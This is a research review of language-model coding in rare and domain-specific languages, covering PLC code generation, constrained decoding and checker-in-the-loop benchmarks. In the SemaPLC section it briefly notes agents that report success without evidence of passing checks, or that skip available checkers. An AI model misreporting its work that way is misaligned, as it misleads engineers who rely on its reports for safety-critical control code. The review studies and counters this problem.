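In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code, a technique called metaprogramming, instead of writing it directly. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters by hand and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-character output passed them all. Using Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse routines for arithmetic and branching, instead of keeping track of every position itself as it had to in raw Brainfuck. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, the number of Brainfuck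 problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for writing generators.

A written description of this strategy didn't help weaker agents, but ready-made helper code greatly helped some of them. With it, Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 solved Brainfuck problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 rose only from 4 to 7. This suggests a company might gain more from giving its assistant a small, tested library for generating in-house code than from writing a longer guide. Reviewers would then have to read the generator, since few people could check 24,500 characters of Brainfuck.

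Some agents benefit more than others from running their code. When Sharma and colleagues varied the number of interpreter runs allowed per problem, Opus 4.6 solved more problems with more runs, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom even without a limit. Sharma and Chopra had earlier let GPT-5.4 revise its programs up to five times after seeing the interpreter's output, but it solved only 6 percent of the Brainfuck problems. Unlike the later agents, it had no workspace where it could build tools and reuse them across problems.

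In less exotic languages, models may solve about as many problems but use more tokens. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave agents 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The five models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy was much the same in all four languages, except that Gemma, a small open model, did much worse in OCaml, the rarest of them. But for the same problems, the agents produced 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python. Qwen, another open model, typically took one step to find its first correct solution in Python and six in OCaml.

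These agents could see every test that decided their score. Wu and colleagues consider this realistic because programmers usually give their tests to an agent. However, in a language with few tests, an agent would have much less evidence that its first five attempts were wrong.

### The same hard tasks in nine languages

The widest comparison on identical tasks is by Giagnorio and colleagues (June 2026). They translated 227 hard programming tasks into nine languages and gave each model each task's description and the first line of the function. Each model tried every task ten times. The table shows the share of attempts that passed all the tests, from the weakest of four models to the strongest.

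| Language | Public GitHub repositories, July 2025 | Correct on the hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 70–89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59–86% |
| R | 981,000 | 40–80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 55–69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 27–84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 45–73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 28–52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0–1% |
| MoonBit | 400 | about 1% |

Success falls slowly over the first seven languages, although Python has about a thousand times as many repositories as Racket. It then drops almost to zero. Popularity isn't the only influence, since three of the four models did better in Lua than in R, even though R has nearly twice as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its resemblance to Python.

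The models tested were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen 2.5 Coder and Qwen 3, which were old by 2026. The training data of the two OpenAI models ended in October 2023, before the first stable release of Gleam in March 2024 and the release of MoonBit's compiler in December 2024. Newer models have probably seen more of both languages and would do better. The near-zero scores are still informative about in-house languages, because a company's private code doesn't become public as models improve. But the models were tested without an interpreter, and the results for agents show how much having one can matter.

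### Training a model on a new language

Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to teach the models the two new languages. The results below are for Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on the hard tasks.

| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five similar examples in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Passages from the documentation in the prompt | 0.9% | 7.1% |
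| A manual written to fit the benchmark | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning on descriptions paired with functions | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-training | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-training and weight transfer | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Developers usually build an assistant by training a base model to continue text and then training it to follow instructions. Further pre-training takes the base model and continues the first stage on whatever code and documentation exist in the new language. This gave better results than fine-tuning on descriptions and functions, probably because it can use far more material. For MoonBit, there were 13.7 million tokens for further pre-training but only 0.5 million for fine-tuning. Across both languages and two model sizes, further pre-training brought success on the hard tasks to roughly 15 percent.

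The resulting model knows the language but is poor at following instructions. Weight transfer restores that ability without another round of training. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the method consists of simple arithmetic on them:

new model = further-trained base model + (instruction-following model − original base model)

The difference in brackets is what the second stage of training added. The calculation can run on an ordinary processor, so it costs almost nothing. A model a quarter of the size reached 22 percent in Gleam and 20 percent in MoonBit with the same method.

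Even the best version failed about two-thirds of the hard MoonBit tasks. The method also requires an open model in both base and instruction-following forms, and a reasonable amount of code. Giagnorio and colleagues had 3,609 files of MoonBit, whereas the team at BMW had to write its 774 training examples by hand. Nobody has shown that further pre-training works with so little code.

### When failures stop being visible

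Code that doesn't compile can't do damage, but a logic error may go unnoticed. The ratio of compile errors to logic errors therefore matters as much for safety as the overall score, and it seems to change with how rare the language is.

Sharma and Chopra measured this on the same 80 problems, using the four esoteric languages above and a fifth, Unlambda. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2 percent, and every solved problem came from the easiest quarter of the set. Three worked examples in the prompt added 0.8 percentage points on average, which could be chance. (The project's website, EsoLang-Bench, gives 3.8 percent as the best overall score in the first version, from March 2026.)

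In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 15 to 20 percent of GPT-5.4's failures were compile errors, and 35 to 60 percent were programs that ran normally but printed the wrong answer. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100 percent of attempts failed before the program could start. In Whitespace, for instance, the model often included visible characters, which the interpreter rejected. Sharma and Chopra conclude that a model first has to learn a language's grammar, after which its main difficulty is expressing the algorithm correctly.

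The results for new general-purpose languages agree with this. In Gleam and MoonBit, between two-thirds and 90 percent of failures were syntax errors. In the more common languages, the figure was usually below 10 percent, though it was about 30 percent in Java. If the pattern holds for industrial DSLs, a model could write more dangerous code in a language it has partly learned than in one it hasn't learned at all.

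Rarity is only part of the explanation, though. Befunge-98 has fewer tagged GitHub repositories than Whitespace (86 against 125), yet the models' Befunge-98 programs usually ran. Grammar probably matters too. Brainfuck ignores every character except its eight commands, so almost any text with matching brackets is a valid program.

The strictness of the compiler also affects the count. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 compile and runtime errors from seven models in four languages:

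| Language | Programs that did not compile | Programs that failed while running |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 23,416 | 11,038 |
| C | 12,304 | 9,135 |
| C++ | 9,953 | 5,605 |
| Java | 6,996 | 8,279 |

Nogueira and colleagues attribute the high number of compile errors in Rust to its stricter compiler. Many of the errors in the study were simple, such as undeclared variables and missing imports. The models also left out basic checks on input and memory, and a C compiler will often accept code without them. The study used older models and excluded programs that ran but gave wrong output, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes each compiler missed.

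Training a model on a rare language can also make its failures harder to notice. After further pre-training or fine-tuning, fewer than 20 percent of the failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors. Suppose these proportions apply to Qwen 2.5 Coder on the hard Gleam tasks. Before the extra training, at most about 33 programs in 100 would parse but be wrong. After further pre-training, about 12 in 100 are correct, but at least 70 would parse but be wrong. Although the model is much better, a parser would accept at least twice as many wrong programs as before. Gleam's type checker would catch some of them.

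### How well these languages represent industrial ones

Esoteric languages probably exaggerate the difficulty of syntax, because their inventors made them awkward on purpose, whereas a company designs a DSL to make its own tasks easy to express. But the esoteric-language benchmarks use short, standard problems with definite answers, such as sorting numbers or finding a common divisor. Someone who asks for a conveyor program or a loan product may give an incomplete description and assume specialist knowledge. Sharma and colleagues present their languages as controlled substitutes for unfamiliar interfaces and don't claim that the scores carry over to industrial code.

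Gleam and MoonBit are closer to normal programming, but they are general-purpose languages with good documentation and active communities. Giagnorio and colleagues chose them partly for those reasons and still spent about 340 hours building the benchmarks. MoonBit's designers also intended it to suit AI models.

The real DSLs in the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues are a better match, but they too had to have some way to check programs automatically. Any benchmark of this kind needs a test oracle to score the answers, so the languages with the weakest checks are the least likely to appear in the results. Joel, Wu and Fard also noted in their survey of low-resource and domain-specific languages that several lack standard benchmarks. Failure rates in the missing languages could be higher or lower, but their users are less likely to find out.

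The tests on real DSLs gave open models a single attempt, while strong agents were tested in esoteric or general-purpose languages. None of these benchmarks measures how a frontier agent performs in Structured Text with a simulator, or in a company's in-house language with only a parser. GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck suggest that the simulator would help a great deal.

Microsoft's figures for accuracy on DSLs, from below 20 percent to as much as 85 percent, are harder to assess because the article credits them to "recent research" without naming a study, the languages or the models, or defining accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' average of 12 percent correct is consistent with the lower figure, but their results give less support to the idea that better prompts can close the gap. DSL-specific instructions and examples raised correctness by 2.4 percentage points on average and lowered it in 6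 of the 18 languages.

Results can also depend heavily on how "accuracy" is defined. When Chargeishvili's specialised model wrote programs from the 100 FORM instructions, 83 percent of them ran. Of those that could be compared with a reference, only 18 percent gave the same result, partly because many of the instructions were vague. An accuracy of 85 percent might therefore mean that an assistant's programs are usually correct, or only that they usually compile.

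## Experiments that give the model a checker or a safer language

An experiment that adds a check to a coding tool can measure four things: whether programs fit the grammar, pass a type checker, satisfy properties that someone has written down, and do what the user wanted. Researchers usually measure the last of these with tests or by comparing a program's output with that of a reference program. A remedy can do very well on one measure and make another worse.

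### Sending error messages back

In the simplest kind of checker in the loop, software passes each program to a compiler and returns the error message to the model:

1. The model writes `MotorSped := 50;` in Structured Text.
2. The compiler reports that nobody has declared `MotorSped`.
3. The model receives the message along with its program and changes the name to `MotorSpeed`.
4. The loop continues until the compiler accepts the program or the attempts run out.

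If the speed should have been 40, the compiler has no objection and the loop ends with a wrong program.

With tool calling, the model decides when to run a compiler, query a language server or look something up. In *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages*, a paper for the DL4Code workshop at NeurIPS 2025, Singh, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2026) compared tool calling with automatic feedback, retrieval of relevant documents into the prompt, and agent workflows. Tool calling helped more in low-resource languages than in well-known ones, which gained more from retrieval and agent workflows. The abstract gives no effect sizes and doesn't specify whether "effective" means that programs compiled or that they worked.

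It does fit with evidence from mainstream languages, where another checker may add little. *Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time* (Nazarova, 2026) reports 104 runs in which agents worked on one web application, either in plain Ruby or with a type-checking tool. They solved 58 percent of the tasks in plain Ruby and 57 to 61 percent with type checking, which took 20 to 28 percent of their time. There were few type errors to catch. Agents also didn't always use an available checker. In TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, they ran the type checker in only one run out of ten.

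The gain can be very large in a rare language, as GPT-5.4's Brainfuck results showed, but error messages alone helped that model little when it had no workspace for building tools. Error messages would also miss the main problem in many DSLs. In configuration files for CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software, everything parses and the mistakes are in what the keys mean, according to Steyert-Woods (2026) in *AI agents know the popular DSLs. Here's how to teach them yours*.

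### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing certain errors, whereas a compiler reports errors only after the model has made them. Each time the model proposes a token, a completion engine checks whether any valid program could begin with the text so far plus that token. If none could, the software sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks again.

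Earlier tools did this for grammar. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) extended it to types in TypeScript. In one of its examples, the variable `num` holds a number and the model has just written `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` expects text.

1. CodeLlama 34B, an open model, wants to continue with `, 10)`. The grammar allows this, but it would pass a number to a function that needs text.
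2. The engine searches for operations that lead from a number to text and finds that `.toString()` does.
3. It blocks the comma and allows the full stop. The model continues with `.toString()`, and the program compiles.

An ordinary compiler can't do this job because it checks whole programs, and almost any half-written program is invalid. The engine rarely has to intervene. With the smallest model in the study, the first token the model proposed was acceptable 99.4 percent of the time.

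Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on the short tasks in HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote functions from descriptions, type constraints cut compile errors by 75 percent on HumanEval and 56 percent on MBPP. Grammar constraints alone would have cut them by at most 9 and 5 percent, because nearly all the errors were type errors. The share of functions that passed their unit tests rose by only 3.5 percent in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6 to 81.8 percent. When the models were asked to repair programs that didn't compile, the relative gain averaged 37 percent.

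### Where the compile errors went

Removing a compile error doesn't always make a program correct. Across the two benchmarks, type constraints made 21 more of Qwen2.5's programs compile, and 15 of those passed the tests. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, 99 more programs compiled, but judging by the published scores, only about 15 of them passed. The other 84 or so were still wrong, but the compiler now accepted them instead of rejecting them.

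A type error is often a sign that the model has misunderstood the task or doesn't know the language well. Blocking the token that would cause the error doesn't fix that underlying problem. Among Gemma's HumanEval programs that compiled, the share that failed the tests rose from about 65 to 68 percent with blocking. For Qwen2.5, it stayed at about 18 percent. So a team whose only check is a compiler would get more working programs from Gemma, the weaker model, but a slightly higher proportion of the programs that compiled would contain undetected errors. Better tests would catch many of these errors. In a language without tests, the compile errors that blocking prevents would have exposed some of the faulty programs.

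The method can also lower the number of correct programs. Mündler and colleagues' completion engine covers only part of TypeScript, so they applied it only to programs that had failed to compile without it. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) applied it to every program from the start. The table gives their HumanEval results at the lowest of three randomness settings.

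| Model | Compiles, unconstrained | Compiles, constrained | Passes tests, unconstrained | Passes tests, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 98.1% | 90.9% | 82.3% | 72.3% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 92.6% | 94.9% | 50.3% | 46.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8% | 90.7% | 35.7% | 32.0% |

CodeLlama's row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a compiler, since more programs compiled and fewer worked.

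Biagiola and colleagues blame the TypeScript features that the engine doesn't support. For example, TypeScript lets a function call a helper that appears further down the file, but the engine doesn't. A model that was about to write such a call has to write something to which it assigns low probability, and it may then keep generating until it runs out of time or tokens. For Qwen, only 3.5 percent of the constrained attempts hit these limits, so such cases explain at most about a third of the ten-point loss.

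Constraints from an engine that covered the whole grammar raised the share of programs that passed the tests by 2.5 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54 percent for a 2-billion-parameter model. With an incomplete engine, the share fell by as much as 97 percent. This supports using constrained decoding for small DSLs, where building a complete engine is realistic. For TypeScript, by contrast, Mündler and colleagues wrote over 11,000 lines of Python to cover only a subset of the language, and the official compiler has more than 427,000 lines.

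Several newer methods try to extend this idea. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) fills each gap in a program with only the names that exist at that point, such as the columns of the database in use. It works for SQL, P4 (a language for network equipment) and TileLang, and by construction it rules out references to names that don't exist. That would stop a model from inventing a column called `due_dat`, but not from choosing `invoice_date` when the user meant `due_date`. *AGDecode* (2026) aims to check facts about values, and would allow a division only if the engine can establish that the divisor isn't zero.

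*Generative Compilation* (2026) fills the unfinished parts of a program with placeholders so that the ordinary compiler can check it while the model is still writing, without a separate engine. This seems a better fit for a company that has an in-house compiler but no staff to write such an engine. Constrained decoding also needs access to the model's token probabilities, so a company that uses a closed model depends on the provider to offer it.

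### Generate, compile, test and repair

A PLC program can pass grammar and type checks and still fail to stop a conveyor in time, so systems for PLC code add checks of behaviour to the loop. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier systems and tests its own against them. LLM4PLC returns messages from a compiler and a model checker to the language model, and a user guides the revisions. Agents4PLC splits the work among several agents and runs the PLCverif model checker inside the loop. AutoPLC, which is designed for manufacturers' dialects, retrieves similar past programs, recommends library functions and uses the compiler for debugging.

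SemaPLC, from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, works inside an existing factory project. Its steps are as follows:

1. The system looks up the project's variables, function blocks and conventions, and the model writes the requested section.
2. The model reviews its code against a checklist that engineers wrote. For example, every output needs something that sets it, and an alarm must not leave a machine part in a dangerous state.
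3. A compiler builds the code together with the rest of the project.
4. The system runs a test copy, forces inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with what the requirement demands.
5. If a check fails, its messages go back to the model. Each check allows two repair attempts.
6. Any edit, however small, cancels all earlier verdicts, and the checks start again.

The system counts a task as finished only if its logs show that the current version passed every required check. It marks the task "unchecked" if the model reports success without that evidence, and "incomplete" if the attempts run out. This addresses the problem of agents ignoring an available checker. It also prevents the common mistake of testing a program, changing one line and delivering the new version without retesting it. Ding uses a similar rule in StruSpec, a tool for music programs. StruSpec turns promised features,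 such as a tempo or pitch range, into conditions that software can check, and the repair loop ends only when a new run meets them.

One of the test cases shows the kind of error that step 4 can catch. A coking refinery needs a setpoint of 500 when flow is low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter fails, and the failure takes priority. In simplified form, the program from Agents4PLC read:

```
IF TransmitterFault THEN SetPoint := 2500; END_IF;
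IF LowFlow THEN SetPoint := 500; END_IF;
```

This compiles, but when both conditions hold, the second line overwrites the first. SemaPLC's first version of the code also compiled, but it used one fixed value for both cases, so the output was 2,500 instead of 500 when the system forced low flow. The model then corrected the selection, and the system repeated its checks.

### What the PLC loop achieved

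Tu and colleagues ran all four systems with the same seven language models, and the scores are averages over those models. The 117 single-block tasks came from the Agents4PLC benchmark. The other 65 tasks, which required code for an existing project, came from ten plant descriptions published in *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025).

| Measure | Kind of outcome | LLM4PLC | AutoPLC | Agents4PLC | SemaPLC |
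|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single blocks with at least 80% of properties proved | Stated properties | 30.2% | 62.4% | 63.9% | 72.6% |
| Project code that compiles | Syntax and types | 58.7% | 81.5% | 71.2% | 89.4% |
| Outputs that match a reference program | Intended behaviour | 22.4 | 31.4 | 30.3 | 52.2 |

Without SemaPLC's tools and written guidance, the same models reached 55.3 percent on the single blocks, so the tools and guidance together added 17 points. Weaker models gained the most. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC beat the best earlier system by only 2.6 points on properties and 1.8 points on outputs. Tu and colleagues didn't repeat the runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. The systems also had different budgets for repair.

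The gap between compiling and working is clearest with GPT-5.5. With SemaPLC, all 65 of its project programs compiled, but they scored 65.4 out of 100 for matching outputs.

The threshold for single blocks is also lenient. The benchmark has about five properties per task, so a typical program can pass while violating one of them, even a safety property such as "the lift never starts without a held workpiece".

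To find out what each check contributes, Tu and colleagues added them one at a time for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the project tasks.

| Checks in the loop | Output correct | Output wrong | No output to compare | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 2.1% | 74.7% | 34,000 |
| Review against the checklist | 30.3% | 9.5% | 60.2% | 60,000 |
| Review and compiler | 43.7% | 16.6% | 39.7% | 74,000 |
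| Review, compiler and test runs | 54.1% | 24.4% | 21.5% | 129,000 |

Correct outputs more than doubled, but wrong ones rose more than tenfold. Tu and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the code worse, because a program that won't run can't produce a wrong value. But whoever receives the code will now more often get a program that runs and gives wrong values. About 8 percent of the outputs produced without checks were wrong, compared with 31 percent with all three checks. Most of the wrong values appeared when the test pushed an input beyond its normal limits, which is when it matters most that a plant's control program is correct.

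The repaired programs may come from harder tasks, much as retries do. Tu and colleagues acknowledge another possible cause, that the model's test scenarios can repeat its misreading of the requirement. The paper doesn't report how many of the programs that SemaPLC accepted as finished later failed the independent scoring, a figure that matters more to a factory than the average score.

The model checker that scored the single blocks reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties for 32 programs, from a separate set, that contained a standard delay timer. The half-second timer in the gripper program is of this kind. Stated properties can also be wrong. Engineers who audited the Agents4PLC benchmark had to revise 53 of its 117 tasks after finding wrong constants, contradictions and properties that any program would satisfy. Simulated equipment is another way to judge behaviour, and Kim and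 colleagues used it to retest PLC systems in PLCWorld.

In KUKA's internal projects, the assistance reportedly cuts PLC development time by 45 percent on average. The reports don't include how many faults remained.

### The case for narrow languages

A team can change the language so that there are fewer mistakes to make, instead of adding checks to an existing one. Joshi (2026) argues for this in *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs*, published on Martin Fowler's website. A domain-specific language (DSL) offers far fewer valid ways to express an idea than Java does, so a handful of examples in the prompt may be enough for a model to use it. A DSL usually comes with a parser or compiler whose error messages can use the terms of the field. Its programs are also short enough for a reviewer to read as a description of what should happen.

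Joshi's main example is Tickloom, a framework for testing systems that run on several machines. A test in which two machines' clocks show different times takes a page of Java with dozens of incidental decisions, but only a few readable lines in Tickloom's DSL. The compiler rejects a scenario that gives a client something to do before specifying which client. The article contains no measurements, and Joshi limits the claim to small languages with a validator.

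Anka provides some measurements. Al Mazrouei (2025), in *Anka*, designed this language for models to write rather than people. It handles data in steps, with one permitted form for each operation and a name for every intermediate result. A program that adds up late invoices might contain:

```
STEP pick_late:
  FILTER invoices WHERE days_overdue > 30 INTO late_invoices
STEP add_up:
  AGGREGATE late_invoices COMPUTE SUM(amount) AS total INTO late_total
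```

Claude 3.5 Haiku had never seen Anka and learned it from a guide of about 100 lines in the prompt. Of its programs, 99.9 percent parsed. Judged by whether the output matched the expected output, it solved 95.8 percent of the tasks in Anka and 91.2 percent in Python. On tasks with several steps, it scored 100 percent in Anka and 60 percent in Python. Many of the Python programs that failed had reused a variable name and lost the earlier data, which Anka's named results are meant to prevent.

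Anka's whole advantage comes from those multi-step tasks, of which there were only ten. On the remaining tasks in the results table, Python was ahead by about half a point, and on the ten labelled "hard" it scored 100 percent to Anka's 90. The overall scores also appear to leave out 20 tasks meant to trigger common errors, since the reported averages are correct only if those tasks are excluded. Al Mazrouei did find a similar multi-step advantage with a second small model, GPT-4o mini. Frontier models of 2026 may not make the Python mistakes that Anka prevents.

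Anka can't prevent mistakes of meaning. If the user asked for invoices at least 30 days overdue, the `>` in the example is wrong, but the program still parses and runs.

### Narrow languages with few examples

Joshi's examples of languages that models write well include SQL, Mermaid (for diagrams) and the configuration files of Kubernetes, which manages software on groups of servers. Joshi concedes that all of these have a great deal of public code, and wonders how smaller models would do with a truly new DSL. A post on kirancodes.me takes the opposite view of DSLs in general, arguing that the drawbacks of a new language have doubled, because its users lose the help of language models on top of the work of designing it and building its tools.

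The benchmarks more often support the pessimistic view. Most of the DSLs that Zhou and colleagues tested are narrow, yet models did badly in them, and instructions and examples in the prompt barely helped. FORM is also narrow, and about a third of the programs that the best general model wrote in it failed to run, even with a syntax guide. By contrast, nearly all programs in Anka parsed.

Anka's familiarity probably explains much of the difference. Its syntax is new, but `FILTER`, `WHERE` and `JOIN` mean roughly what they mean in SQL or data libraries, and the tasks are common in the Python code that models are trained on. FORM and DSLs with a lot of specialist vocabulary lack that advantage. So a narrow language seems to help if it also expresses familiar ideas in the words usually used for them. A team can often meet that condition for a new data pipeline, but Structured Text and Verilog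 already exist, and part of their difficulty comes from the machines and circuits they are used to program or describe.

### Borrowing a familiar language

A compromise is to let the model write something familiar and have other software convert it into the specialised language. *Synthetic Programming Elicitation and Repair* (2024), an early version of the UCLID5 work by Mora and colleagues, has the model write in an intermediate language close to what it tends to produce. If the model writes `x = 0` without declaring `x`, which UCLID5 forbids, the tool adds the declaration. This approach also produced the pedestrian-crossing model with the wrong keyword, because the repairs are designed only to make the code compile.

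InfoQ's *Your Next DSL Author Is a Language Model* (September 2026) proposes "Typed Domain Grounding", in which a company embeds its DSL in a mainstream typed language. Each DSL command is then an ordinary function, so the existing compiler can check the model's output and produce error messages for repairing it. The company doesn't have to write a parser or type checker, and the model has already learned the surrounding syntax. The article's example is kUML, a software-diagram tool embedded in the language Kotlin.

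This method directly improves how often the code compiles, and how many errors that rules out depends on the design of the DSL. In kUML's introductory example, an order has an attribute with `type = status`, where `status` is a Kotlin variable. If the model misspells it, the code doesn't compile. Another attribute has `type = "UUID"`, which is a plain string, so the compiler won't catch a misspelling, though kUML's own validation might. In the same example, an order contains one or more items, written `"1..*"`. If the model wrote `"1"` instead, the diagram would be valid but would wrongly limit each order to one item.

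Koziolek and colleagues, at the engineering company ABB, did something similar for control diagrams. Their model writes a short text notation that lists only the blocks, connections and settings. Ordinary software then adds the coordinates and converts the result into the control system's format, so the model can't get those parts wrong. With GPT-5, 98.6 percent of the required connections were correct. This figure measures agreement with an expected diagram, not how a plant behaves. If each of the 32 connections in the paper's running example had an independent 1.4 percent chance of being wrong, about 36 percent of diagrams of that size would contain at least one error that an engineer would have to find.

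## What accepted programs still get wrong

Researchers count undetected errors by running the same programs through a weak check and then a stronger one. If the stronger check never rejects a correct program, every program that passes the weak check but fails the stronger one contains an error that a user with only the weak check would have missed. The resulting count is then a minimum. Some of the stronger checks below do reject correct programs, so their counts may include programs without errors.

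### A factory that responds to the program

PLCWorld, the source of the gripper example, runs Structured Text programs against simulated factory equipment. After each scan, the simulator applies the program's outputs and advances the equipment by one scan interval (10 milliseconds in one task), so a closing gripper closes a little further. It then calculates new sensor readings from the equipment's state, and the program reads them at the start of the next scan.

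The sensor readings therefore depend on what the program did. If a tester played back a recorded list of readings instead, the "workpiece held" signal would arrive on schedule even if the program had never closed the gripper.

Kim and colleagues wrote 100 tasks, half about moving devices and half about handling workpieces. An easy task involves one basic function, a medium task several functions of one job, and a hard task several jobs that compete for the same equipment. Each task has a few operating conditions, such as a slower gripper or a different starting position, which makes 473 cases. The model receives the permitted range of each condition but not the exact test values.

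Each case gets separate scores for success and safety. It counts as a success if the equipment reaches the required state by the deadline, with the required steps in the right order. It counts as a safety violation if the program breaks a stated safety rule at any point, for example by giving conflicting commands or moving a device into a prohibited area. The violation still counts if the task succeeds.

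To test the scoring, the team ran its own reference programs, which succeeded in all 473 cases without a violation. Another 72 alternative solutions also succeeded without a violation in the cases the team tried. The team then wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs, and the scoring caught each one under at least one condition. But the team has not compared the simulated equipment with measurements from real machines. The simulator also ignores contact forces, so a simulated workpiece can't slip out of a gripper that holds it too loosely.

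Six models each wrote a program for every task in a single attempt, without tools, and repeated the whole set three times. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 percent of both the easy and the medium cases, and in 24.5 percent of the hard ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 97 percent of the easy cases and 14 percent of the hard ones. The hard tasks also have far more inputs and outputs (128 on average in the motion tasks, against 9 for the easy ones), so competition for equipment may not be the only reason for the lower success rates.

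Some runs completed the task but broke a safety rule while doing it. This happened in 16 of GPT-5.5's 889 successful runs and 71 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 758. A test that checked only whether the workpiece arrived would have accepted these runs.

### How much a format check misses

Kim and colleagues define the Execution Gap as the share of cases, among those whose program passed some earlier check, in which the program then failed the task, broke a safety rule, or both. The corresponding measure in the theoretical section is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which counts programs rather than cases.

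The earlier check in the main results is weak. It parses the program and confirms that it has the required structure, declares its inputs and outputs correctly and uses only features that the simulator supports. It doesn't include an industrial compiler or a proof. GPT-5.5's programs passed this check in 1,393 cases, and in 520 of those they then failed or broke a safety rule, an Execution Gap of 37 percent.

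The paper's counts also allow a rough calculation of the check's false acceptance rate, again by cases.

| Model | Cases accepted by the format check | Execution Gap | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 37% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 49% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 31% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 33% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 65% | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 88% | 14% |

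The format check caught 86 percent of GPT-4o's bad cases and 5 percent of GPT-5.5's. Iyengar found the same tendency with Python tests. GPT-5.5 is still by far the better choice, since 62 percent of its cases succeeded without a violation, compared with 2 percent for GPT-4o. But a team that relied on a format check to reject most of GPT-4o's bad code would be wrong to expect the same after switching to GPT-5.5.

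The last column treats every rejected case as bad, which is probably slightly unfair, because dialects of Structured Text differ and a strict tool can reject working code. MATIEC, an open-source compiler, rejected 31 of the team's 100 reference programs over the notation for converting or mixing number types.

Most of the bad cases didn't reach a valid end state in time. To check whether the deadlines were too tight, the team reran the same programs with twice as long to finish, and only 45 of 2,429 late cases succeeded. The others were mostly stuck rather than slow, although some tasks also have internal deadlines that the team left unchanged.

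### Workflows with their own checks

Kim and colleagues also tested the four PLC workflows described in the previous section, using GPT-5.5 in each. They had to adapt the workflows; for example, they ran LLM4PLC without the person who normally guides its revisions, and they rebuilt Agents4PLC from its paper because the public release was incomplete. They also ran each workflow only once per task, with a limited budget, so the results may not apply to the original workflows.

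| Workflow | Execution Gap after the format check | The workflow's own check | Cases that passed it | Bad cases among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, for comparison | 39% | None | – | – |
| AutoPLC | 41% | Compiler | 452 | 179 (40%) |
| LLM4PLC | 44% | Compiler | 469 | 208 (44%) |
| SemaPLC | 46% | Compiler and test runs | 414 | at least 172 (42%) |
| Agents4PLC | 49% | Proof of stated properties | 40 | 3 (8%) |

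None of the workflows had a smaller gap than the single attempt. They may not be worse, since the differences in task success could be due to chance. Tu and colleagues had also found that SemaPLC added little when the model was GPT-5.5.

The SemaPLC paper does not state how often accepted programs are wrong, but the system's results show that in at least 42 percent of the cases that passed its compiler and test runs, the program failed in the simulated plant. In 20 percent, it broke a safety rule. On a sample of 18 tasks, SemaPLC used a median of 524,000 tokens per task, compared with 11,500 for a single attempt.

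The lack of improvement may be partly because the checks seldom led to a change. On the same 18 tasks, AutoPLC revised its first program twice and LLM4PLC five times. A program that lifts too early still compiles without errors, so the model has nothing to repair.

The Agents4PLC results are less encouraging for formal verification than they look in the table. The model checker had two minutes for each attempt and ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks. It proved the stated properties for 11 tasks, and 37 of the 40 cases in those tasks succeeded. It found that the final program violated a property in another 14 tasks, but 49 of the 53 cases in those tasks succeeded too. Across these 25 tasks, the model checker accepted 43 percent of the successful cases and 43 percent of the unsuccessful ones. By the formula in the theoretical section, a check with equal acceptance rates does not change the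 odds.

These two groups had only seven unsuccessful cases in total, so the match is partly luck. Still, the match suggests that the programs with a verdict did well because their tasks were simple enough for the model checker to finish, not because the proof filtered out bad programs. The language model wrote the properties itself, and presumably some of them forbade things the task allowed.

### The misread sensor

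The three failures among the 40 proved cases all came from one program. Its task was to release a workpiece from a gripper onto a prepared receiver. An input called X22 turns on once the receiver has the workpiece. GPT-5.5 took the signal to mean that the receiver was ready for it. In simplified form, with a readable name for X22, the controller did this:

```
IF WorkpieceReceived THEN GripOpen := TRUE; END_IF;
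```

The gripper opens only after the signal turns on. The signal can't turn on until the workpiece lies on the receiver, and the workpiece can't get there until the gripper opens. In the simulation the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of the three conditions.

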